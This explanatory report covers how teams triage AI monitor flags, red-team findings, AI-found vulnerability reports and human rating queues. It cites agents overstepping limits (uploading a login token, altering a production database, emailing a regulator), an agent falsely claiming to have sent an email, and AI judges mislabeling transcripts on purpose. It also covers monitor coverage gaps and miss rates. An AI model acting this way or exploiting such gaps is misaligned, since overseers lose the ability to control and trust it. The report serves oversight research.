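Some false alarms come from agents that behaved well. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the task turned harmful, depending on the model behind the monitor. A security team may want to know about the harmful request, but for someone looking for misbehaving agents, these transcripts waste places in the review queue.

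A flag can also point to the wrong part of a transcript. The monitor that caught 95.6% of the split-up tasks placed its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm in at most 17% of them. The first flag usually came too early. A reviewer who goes straight to the flagged message may find nothing wrong there and clear a transcript that turns harmful 40 messages later.

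These catch rates and floors come from one small open model, Gemma 4, which generated all the transcripts and powered the monitors. Larger monitors may have lower floors, so a team should measure its own monitor's floor on harmless transcripts before promising a review budget.

### Adding more automated stages

Developers can lower the false-alarm rate by having a second stage check what the first one flags. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, does this for individual actions. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. In one case, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and in another, an agent tried to alter a production database. Auto mode aims to stop such actions without asking the user about every step. It instead passes each action through a classifier, according to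 Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The blog gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's error rates for each stage:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also discards about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. If ten of 10,000 actions were harmful, the first stage alone would flag about 850 harmless actions and nine harmful ones. The two stages together would flag about 40 harmless actions and eight harmful ones. Missing one more harmful action to avoid 810 false alarms is worthwhile for most teams, but 52 examples are too few to measure the loss well. Sampling error alone means the true miss rate could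 be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

OpenAI's newer monitoring has more stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity, rather than its text, for signs of misbehavior. The others are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

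If each layer passes on only the transcripts that look suspicious, small losses multiply. Suppose there are four layers, and each passes on 10% of the harmless transcripts it receives and 95% of the harmful ones. Of 20 million harmless transcripts, only 2,000 would reach a person, a manageable number. But nearly a fifth of the harmful transcripts would not reach a person (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), even though each layer misses only 5% of those it receives.

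GovAI objects to how Anthropic reports on its monitoring of internal agents because Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a reviewer. GovAI asks companies to publish how many reach a reviewer, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how much time passes between an attack and its detection. It knew of no developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic that had published anything about this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's October account goes further than its March one, with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail).

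The extra layers may also affect reviewers' ownership of their decisions, because reviewers who receive an AI's completed investigation with the transcript may anchor on its conclusion. Hiding the conclusion at first would reduce that risk but slow the review.

Speed matters more in reviewing agent actions than in reviewing documents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay therefore probably comes before the order, while the case moves through the layers and waits for someone to open it.

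### Putting the riskiest cases first

When more flagged cases arrive than a team can review, it can take them in order of arrival or start with the riskiest. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, compared the two approaches in a simulated disaster hospital where AI agents assigned scarce beds to patients. The patients came in pairs that had identical medical needs but differed in one other way, such as nationality or religion. A pair counted as biased if the two patients had different outcomes. Separate AI auditors then checked the decisions.

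With unlimited capacity, the auditors reviewed every biased pair and caught 81.6% of them. When they could do only one review per time step and took cases as they arrived, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased pairs and caught 56.2% of the total. They still caught 85.7% of the biased pairs they reviewed, so the whole loss came from pairs they didn't review. Human auditors might do worse, because a growing queue gives them a reason to spend less time on each case.

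Arslan then had the auditors start with decisions that ended in a denial or whose explanation mentioned a protected attribute such as religion. At the same capacity, they reviewed 91.7% of the biased pairs and caught 79.2%. The increase in the share reviewed was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the increase in the share caught was not (*p* = 0.092).

These percentages fit small counts. When the auditors reviewed pairs in order of arrival, they would have reviewed 21 of 32 biased pairs and caught 18. In order of risk, they would have reviewed 22 of 24 and caught 19. The agents seem to have made fewer biased decisions in the second run, although both runs used the same patients. On these counts, the auditors caught only one more biased pair, and much of the improvement in the catch rate comes from the smaller total.

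The risk rule also suited the task unusually well. If only one patient in a pair gets a bed, the pair is biased by definition and contains a denial. A team looking for sabotage rarely has a clue so closely tied to what it wants to find. As in the radiology queue, putting some cases first makes the others wait, so reviewers might never reach a biased decision with a harmless-looking explanation.

Still, the simulation supports ordering a queue by risk when the only alternative is order of arrival, since arrival time is unrelated to harm. The simulation doesn't test whether the same auditors would have done better with a shuffled sample or a strict filter.

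### When the monitor has the same blind spots

Extra stages help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors read every transcript and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of harmful transcripts get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first missed, 5% do, and if they miss the same transcripts, 10% do.

Developers have a reason to use closely related models anyway, because stronger models tend to be better monitors. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing risk and at working out what the user wanted. Their reviewer is a Codex agent running on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Making it a separate agent removes one source of error, since the main agent's training to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The separation doesn't necessarily remove errors that come from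 the training the two models share. If both models treat copying a password into a log file as normal, the agent will do it and the reviewer will approve it.

Arslan's simulation, in which every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, suggests that separating decision-making from auditing is useful even when both use the same model. When the same call made and audited each decision, it flagged well under 1% of them. Separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on which of five policies they were checking. These rates measure disagreement rather than accuracy, so some of the flags may have been wrong. With unlimited capacity, the auditors missed about seven of the 38 biased pairs they reviewed. A different model might have caught some of those, but the simulation included no other model.

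Ranking and filtering both fail when the monitor doesn't recognize a harmful transcript and gives it a low score. Ranking puts the transcript at the bottom of the queue, and filtering removes it. Adding reviewers at the top of the queue won't help, so the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor's score, such as a random sample of low-scoring transcripts or complaints from people the agent affected.

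OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to find problems on a large scale. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges searched ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user's mood got worse, then examined whether the assistant had caused it. They rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. The user's mood serves as a filter, and the severity score could be used to rank what remains. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, the assistant supplied code that deleted whole rows of a spreadsheet, and the mistake was clear only because the user came back upset about the lost data.

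The selected conversations are only twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, which makes the method a weak filter. If 1% of the other conversations contained a violation, 98% of those selected would still be harmless. The method can also miss harm that pleases the user. Sheahan describes a conversation in which the assistant helped write what may have been a romance scam, and the judges found it only because the user's messages sounded distressed. When a coding agent works alone overnight, no user is there to react, though an angry message the next morning might reveal the harm.

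GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to those of human experts than the ratings of two older OpenAI models, and it found more of the real problems. This favors using the strongest available model as the monitor, but a model from the same family as the agent may share its blind spots, which favors using one from a different family. A team can use both and have people read the transcripts on which they disagree. This method misses harmful transcripts that both models score low.

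### Actions that no monitor scores

All of these calculations assume that the monitor sees every transcript. In the Auto-review illustration, 93% of the actions happen inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never sees them. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review therefore doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, and that other monitoring has to cover that risk. Checking whole transcripts can fill part of the gap, but only after the actions have run.

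Auto mode may have a similar gap. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on 128 permission scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. But many of the risky actions never reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have stopped them.

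Monitoring actions afterward also has gaps. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's March system left less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic uncovered, but 0.1% of 20 million transcripts would be 20,000, or 20 times the number of moderate alerts. Coverage was lower across a wider range of agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent inside OpenAI estimating how much of its agents' activity the monitoring reached as of July 21. METR estimated that it reached roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

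Coverage limits recall. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful transcripts it reads, and harm is equally common in those it doesn't read, then reading 75% of all transcripts gives an overall recall of 68%, and reading 94% gives 85%. Recall is lower if agents misbehave more often in unmonitored setups, which tend to be new or unusual.

OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise. By October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other outside groups would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring as one of three sources of evidence about its models, along with fixed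 tests and adversarial audits.

A random audit of low-scoring transcripts won't find transcripts that the monitor never received, because those have no score and can't be sampled. To detect them, the team needs an independent count of what its agents did, for example from the servers that run the models, to compare with the monitor's log.

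## Sorting red-team findings and vulnerability reports

Monitors look for failures in agents' everyday work. Developers also use red teaming to provoke failures before they release a model. People used to write each test and read each result. AI can now write and run the tests, so a team can produce far more results than it can read.

Bloom is an open-source tool that generates tests for one behavior at a time, such as self-preservation. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to test 16 models on four behaviors, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behavior. The tests took only a few days to design and generate, and they produced 19,200 transcripts. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read them all.

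The search for security flaws in software has the same problem. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes a security company's account of an AI scan that cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, having people check them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

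### From a probe to a confirmed failure

Anthropic has used Petri, its open-source auditing tool, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. A triage pipeline built around a tool like this has five steps:

1. **Generate.** Researchers describe scenarios in short "seed instructions". An AI auditor plays the user and simulates any tools, while the model under test responds. In Petri's first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models.
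2. **Judge.** Another AI scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, such as deception, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and how concerning the behavior is overall. It also writes a summary, justifies its scores and quotes the relevant passages.
3. **Merge.** Software groups findings that seem to describe the same failure and keeps one from each group.
4. **Rank.** The remaining findings go in order of severity.
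5. **Confirm.** People read from the top and decide which failures are real.

A low-ranked finding stays on the list, though no one may ever review it. Findings are lost earlier, when the judge scores them below a cutoff or when a new failure is wrongly merged with an old one. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) gives examples from an AI system that looks for flaws in software. Three of its misses happened late in the process, when the system dropped one flaw while consolidating its findings and misjudged two others.

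Petri's scores let researchers search and filter for the transcripts they want to read. In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a reviewer first sees a list of seeds with their scores, then opens a transcript with the judge's notes linked to the messages that support them. The links make a score quick to check. But the reviewer learns the AI's verdict before reading the transcript, which can anchor their own judgment.

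### How often judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with scores from 11 AI judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation with people of 0.86, where 1 means both put the transcripts in the same order. The second best had 0.75. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores, which helps a filter with a high cutoff. However, the researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying mistakes the top two judges made, so agreement could be lower on new behaviors.

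In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another in 88.9% of comparisons and an AI judge agreed with them in 86.7%, so by that measure the judge was nearly as good as a second person.

A high average can hide weak agreement on the hardest cases. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models would help people break the rules of honest research. Its two AI judges gave the same verdict on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses. But when three people checked a sample of 1,000, the judges agreed with them least on covert prompts, where the people also agreed least with one another. Red teams are often most interested in such cases, and a second AI judge may not reveal the problem.

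The choice of judge can also determine whether a human reviewer sees a failure. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had two judges score nearly 150 Petri audits of Claude Opus 4.8. On the dimension for putting a user's wishes ahead of the operator's instructions, one judge, Claude Opus 5, never gave a score above 4, while the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 17 transcripts a 5 or higher. A filter with a cutoff of 5 would therefore send reviewers 17 transcripts if GPT-5.6 Sol were the judge and none if Claude Opus 5 were.

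To choose a judge, Ahlqvist and colleagues labeled 65 transcripts by hand for signs that the model knew it was being tested. A judge that scored one dimension at a time matched their labels better than Petri's default, which scores all dimensions at once. But all 65 transcripts had already been flagged for this behavior, so the comparison can't show how often a judge misses it altogether.

The judge in the code-auditing study decided whether each finding matched a known vulnerability. In a sample of 50 drawn from all findings, including ones the judge had rejected, it agreed with two security researchers on 48. The other two were real matches that the judge had rejected. Only one of the findings it accepted in the full evaluation was wrong, so someone who read only those would think the judge was almost perfect.

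A judge might also give wrong scores on purpose. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. This is another reason for people to read some low-scoring transcripts.

### Reports that overwhelm software maintainers

Software projects invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay rewards called bug bounties. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), only about 5% of the reports curl received in the first half of 2025 described real vulnerabilities, and about 20% were "AI slop", which often described flaws that didn't exist. LWN reports that Stenberg tried asking people to declare their use of AI, banning those who used it and shaming them publicly. None of this worked well enough, and curl ended its bounty in early 2026.

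The reports then improved, but there were more of them. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. Better reports can take longer to assess because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

Ellis (2026) argues in *Needle problem?* that real and worthless reports have both increased tenfold, and that this is breaking triage queues designed never to miss anything. Suppose a team can read 100 reports a month and used to receive 100, of which 15 were real. If both kinds increase tenfold, 15% of reports are still real, but the team now misses about 135 of the 150 real ones.

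Projects have responded by limiting or moving their intake. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and since October 26 it has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google froze its bug bounty for open-source software. Public handling lets more people help read the reports without an AI filtering any out. But attackers can read them too, so curl still handles the most serious ones in private.

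The software company Elastic uses AI to triage its reports instead. It received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) says that its system matches human decisions 85% of the time and costs $2 per report. The 85% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many reports were valid, because if Elastic's reports were confirmed at curl's rate, a program that rejected every report would also match human decisions about 85% of the time.

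### What counts as a valid finding

In November 2026, an Anthropic scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong in three. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Counting ordinary bugs as valid raises the batch's validity rate from 11% to 91%.

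| Reports | Valid | What counted as valid |
|---|---|---|
| All reports to curl, first half of 2025 | 5% | Vulnerabilities confirmed by curl |
| All reports to curl, spring 2026 | 15–16% | Vulnerabilities confirmed by curl |
| Anthropic's scan of curl, November 2026 | 11% | Vulnerabilities confirmed by curl |
| The same scan | 91% | Any real bug |
| Anthropic's findings reviewed by outside firms, to November 2026 | 94.2% | Real vulnerabilities, including duplicates and ones maintainers won't fix |

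Because the flaws in the batch were so minor, Stenberg is considering whether curl should stay in the scanning program. Yet in September the same scanner had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. A filter that rejected everything from this scanner would save a lot of work, but it would also have rejected that report.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic has also scanned open-source projects with the same model. By November 2, its public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at their request. That left about 28,400 candidates, three quarters of the total, neither reviewed by an outside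 firm nor reported to maintainers. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws.

Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step", but faster review alone would not clear the backlog. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had gone on to maintainers, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Findings also go stale while they wait. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

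With a backlog this large, a lot depends on the severity ranking, and Claude tends to overrate severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them real but only 62.4% high or critical. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% high or critical. If nearly every finding is rated "high", the rating does little to sort the queue. The Glasswing figures cover only findings the model had rated high or critical, so they also can't show how often it underrated a serious flaw.

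### Near-copies at the top of the list

Ranking findings by severity can fill the top of a reviewer's list with near-duplicates, even when the scores are accurate. If one failure is severe and easy to trigger, an automated auditor will find it repeatedly, and every copy will score high. When Bloom's setting for test variety is 0.2, for example, a set of 50 tests contains only ten scenarios, each in five versions. Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios with a high average score tended to score high in every version, so two scenarios could fill the top ten places.

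Petri audits can be similarly lopsided. In the standard audits Ahlqvist and colleagues ran on GPT-5.5, 21 transcripts scored 5 or more for concerning behavior. In ten of those, the main problem was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator.

Ranking for variety reduces this repetition by lowering a finding's score if it resembles something already on the list. Search researchers call one common version maximal marginal relevance. A simple form is

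adjusted score = severity − *w* × similarity

where similarity is measured against the most similar finding already listed, and *w* sets the size of the penalty. The most severe finding goes first. The team then recalculates the scores, adds the finding with the highest one, and repeats.

The following example uses invented numbers, with *w* at 0.5. The severities run from 0 to 1, and A1 is already on the list.

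| Finding | What the agent did | Severity | Similarity to A1 | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Claimed to have sent an email when it had no way to | 0.95 | – | Listed first |
| A2 | Same as A1, with another recipient | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| A3 | Same as A1, with another subject | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| B | Really sent an email, without the required approval | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| C | Encouraged a user's delusion | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
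| D | Stopped following a required format | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

If no finding resembles a later entry more than it resembles A1, these scores stay the same as the list grows. The final order is A1, C, D, B, A2, A3. A reviewer with time for four findings would see all four kinds of failure, whereas the first four in order of severity (A1, A2, A3 and B) cover only two kinds.

The penalty can be too large. If *w* were 1, B's score would fall to 0.10, and a trivial finding unlike anything else could overtake it. Pushing copies down the list also hides how often a failure occurs, so the team should show the number of similar findings next to the first one. In software, that number may indicate urgency. According to new Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, bugs found with AI often surface from several researchers on the same day. Attackers with the same tools could presumably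 find them too.

### When merging deletes a new failure

Merging also removes A2 and A3, but it can remove B as well. If the team merges everything with a similarity of 0.75 or more, only A1, C and D remain. A1 and B both involve an email, but they have different causes, so a fix that stops the agent from making false claims would not stop it from skipping approvals. Ranking for variety keeps B on the list, in fourth place.

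In software, a new flaw often looks like an old one. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces a fix, researchers use AI to search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fix. A report of such a gap will share most of its wording with the original report, so a program that compares text may discard it as a duplicate. A better test is to apply the old fix and run the new report's reproducer, the code that demonstrates the problem. If the problem still occurs, the report describes a flaw the fix did not cover.

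Merging too little also causes problems. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of its totals fell in November because many findings it had reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings. Its public ledger keeps an entry for each duplicate, so merges stay on record. But if Anthropic merges a finding before revealing its details, outsiders see only a date and a coded fingerprint, and can't check whether the two flaws were the same.

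When a red team merges several findings into one, it can leave the others attached to the one it kept and have people read a random sample of them, as lawyers do with unread documents.

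## Choosing which model outputs human raters judge

Red teaming shows developers how a model fails, but to improve its ordinary answers they also need people to rate them. Usually a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, an AI that gives any answer a score. A standard formula for this, the Bradley-Terry model, is

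P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where *r* is an answer's score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a rater should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Developers also use ratings to evaluate finished models, by comparing how often people prefer each one's answers.

### Three points where an AI can select

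Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts, generates eight answers to each and can pay for 10,000 human comparisons. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so there are 2.8 million possible comparisons, and people will judge fewer than 0.4% of them. An AI can influence which ones at three points:

1. It can choose which prompts people rate, such as those where the reward model is least certain.
2. It can choose which candidate answers they see, such as the two that the reward model scores highest.
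3. It can rate some answers itself and send only the rest to people.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system in which people label a "gold" set of answer pairs, and language models guided by those labels produce a much larger "silver" set. Each new round favors pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. In a second stage, reward models select further training data without human involvement.

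The choice of comparisons also affects whose preferences the model learns. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), people label a limited number of comparisons and an AI labels the others. The study evaluates each way of choosing which comparisons people label by how well the labels represent different kinds of users. If the AI predicts most users' preferences well, human labels may be more useful for the users whose preferences it predicts badly.

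### Sending people the ratings an AI is unsure about

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the third kind of selection in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. Careful human raters had already supplied reference labels.

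The AI rater made 50 attempts at each sentence, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, picking out quotes and giving a verdict. Its final rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict. In the first experiment, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without AI help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the roughly five people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

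The researchers then kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's majority vote otherwise. The first row of this table follows from the other two:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people got about 30 more right than the AI did. That raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly higher than the AI's accuracy alone. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because the system gave them only the sentences where they were better.

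### Why help for raters needed routing

The researchers also tested whether AI help would make raters more accurate on the uncertain sentences, showing separate groups different parts of the AI's work. Accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw search results and selected quotes without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Individual raters given this help were right 73.3% of the time.

When the AI's verdict was correct, the quotes raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotes and 61.5% without, not a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored the long text.

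In another experiment, more people rated the uncertain sentences with the quotes, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's confident ratings gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

When people rated every sentence, the same help did not make them more accurate than the AI. On sentences where the AI was confident, it was 92% accurate, so the help would have had to raise people's accuracy from 82% to above that. Routing removed those sentences from the set people rated, and on the rest they only had to beat the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

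Practice may explain some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help reached 82.7% on the full set, and routing brought the total to 90.3%. By then the quotes made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistance still improves raters' accuracy.

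### Routing as a filter

Routing kept 85% of the sentences from the raters, so it was a filter with a cutoff at 0.62. It worked fairly well, since the 280 sentences it sent to raters were 15% of the total but contained 47% of the AI's errors, about 111 of 236. The other 125 errors were in sentences that the AI rated alone, so better raters could not have fixed them. They made up about three quarters of the errors left at the final accuracy of 91.3%.

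The method depends on calibration, and Jain and colleagues found that their rater's confidence was fairly well calibrated. But agreement among 50 attempts measures only consistency. If a false claim is common on the web, all 50 attempts may repeat it, and the AI will accept it with full confidence. The researchers also chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the improvement might be smaller on new data. It doesn't depend on one exact cutoff, though, since a range of cutoffs below 0.74 beat the AI alone.

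Routing also makes human ratings a misleading measure of the AI rater. Someone who checked it only on the sentences people rated would estimate its accuracy at 60.5% instead of 87.7%.

### Asking people about part of an assessment

A system can ask people about one aspect of each item instead of sending them whole items. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and the strength of its evidence. A selection rule then chose which aspects would use a human score, and a statistical model combined all the scores to predict the reviewers' average overall rating.

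In the simplest version of their method, the value of a human score for one aspect is

value = β² × Var(*h*)

Here *h* is the part of the human score that the AI's scores don't predict, and β is how strongly that part affects the overall rating. Suppose *h* has a variance of 0.09 for clarity and 0.04 for novelty, and β is 1 for clarity and 3 for novelty. Multiplying each variance by β² gives 0.09 for clarity and 0.36 for novelty. Asking about novelty is therefore four times as useful, even though people and the AI differ more about clarity.

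This may explain why choosing the aspects where people and the AI disagreed most worked worse than the rules based on value. GPT-5-mini's direct overall ratings were off by an average of 1.9 points. A model trained on its ten aspect scores was off by about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human score reduced the error to below 0.55. With two OpenAI models, two or three human scores were enough to match predictions from all ten. A weaker Google model needed four or five.

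A rule that chose the same aspects for every paper beat one that adapted to each paper, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn the more complicated rule. The aspects chosen most often were the rigor of the evidence and originality.

In this study, a language model extracted the human scores from finished reviews, and the target was the rating those same reviewers had given. No reviewer answered selected questions. The result therefore shows that a few aspects carry most of the information in a review, but it doesn't show that reviewers would save 70% to 80% of their time. Someone usually has to read most of a paper to judge its evidence, even if that is the only question, and the same would be true of a long agent transcript.

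### Testing a different queue before adopting it

Sending people the least certain cases misses confident errors, but replacing those cases with others may be worse. Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, propose spending a little of the review budget to find out. They tested the method on AI systems that detect network attacks, with enough budget to review 10% of cases:

1. Fill the queue with the cases the detector is least certain about.
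2. Use a second score to nominate replacements for up to a third of the queue. Here the score was higher when a case's predicted label was unusual given the predictions for connected devices or events.
3. Pair each replacement with a case it would displace, and have people label randomly chosen pairs. A replacement wins if the detector was wrong about it and right about the other case.
4. Make the remaining swaps if a statistical model gives at least a 95% chance that they will correct more errors. Drop them if the chance falls below 5% or the test reaches its limit without a decision.

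Every label in the test counts toward the budget. The table shows the average number of errors corrected on four datasets, each with a type of attack absent from the detector's training data. Trust Score is an existing method that ranks cases by how well the training data supports the detector's prediction.

| Dataset | Least certain first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | 225 | 328 | 201 |
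| CICIDS | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit beat the uncertainty queue on all four datasets, after using 5% to 7% of the budget to decide whether to adopt the proposed replacements. Trust Score beat the queue on two and did worse on the other two, so a team that adopted it without a test could have lost corrections. On a separate dataset, adopting the replacements would have cut corrections from 1,120 to 863, but PairAudit rejected them early and still produced 1,097.

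The researchers used the datasets' own labels in place of reviewers' judgments, so the simulated reviews contained no mistakes. They also selected the tasks retrospectively and treated every error as equally important. Nobody has yet shown similar gains on ratings of language model outputs.

The fact-checking study suggests that it can be hard to find a better set of sentences for raters to check than the ones the AI is uncertain about. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the uncertain sentences but only about 7.6% of the confident ones. If a third of the 280 uncertain sentences were replaced with random confident ones, that third would contain about seven errors instead of 37. For a second score to be worth adopting for accuracy alone, the confident sentences selected with it would need an error rate several times the average for confident sentences.

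### AI judges that favor a position

An AI that compares answers can also have a position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In those pairs, the summary they chose changed with the order.

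The favored position was usually the one next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, the judge DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first position both times in 52% of pairs and the second in 1%. When the article came last, it picked the first both times in 7% and the second in 26%. A developer who corrects a judge's position bias therefore has to redo the correction after rearranging the prompt.

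Judges also differ in how strongly an answer's position affects their preferences. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second position, GPT-4o-mini moderately preferred it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that the bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. Those are also the pairs that developers most need judged carefully.

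Scoring answers one at a time does not fully remove order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges favor scores at certain positions in the list of options. When a prompt asks about several criteria, their order also changes the scores.

### From the judge's input to the rater's list

The order in which an AI receives a list can affect how it ranks the items, and this can in turn influence the people who read the ranking. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small language models lists of films or books to rank for a user, and shuffled each list 20 times. For lists of 25, the average Kendall's τ between rankings of the same list was 0.58 to 0.70. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put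 in opposite orders, so shuffling reversed the order of 15% to 21% of pairs on average.

In the detailed results for one model, items late in the input were more likely to reach the top five. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) found the opposite problem in another ranking model, which did worse when the relevant passage was not at the start. If human raters see only the top five, an answer can miss human review because of its position in the AI's input.

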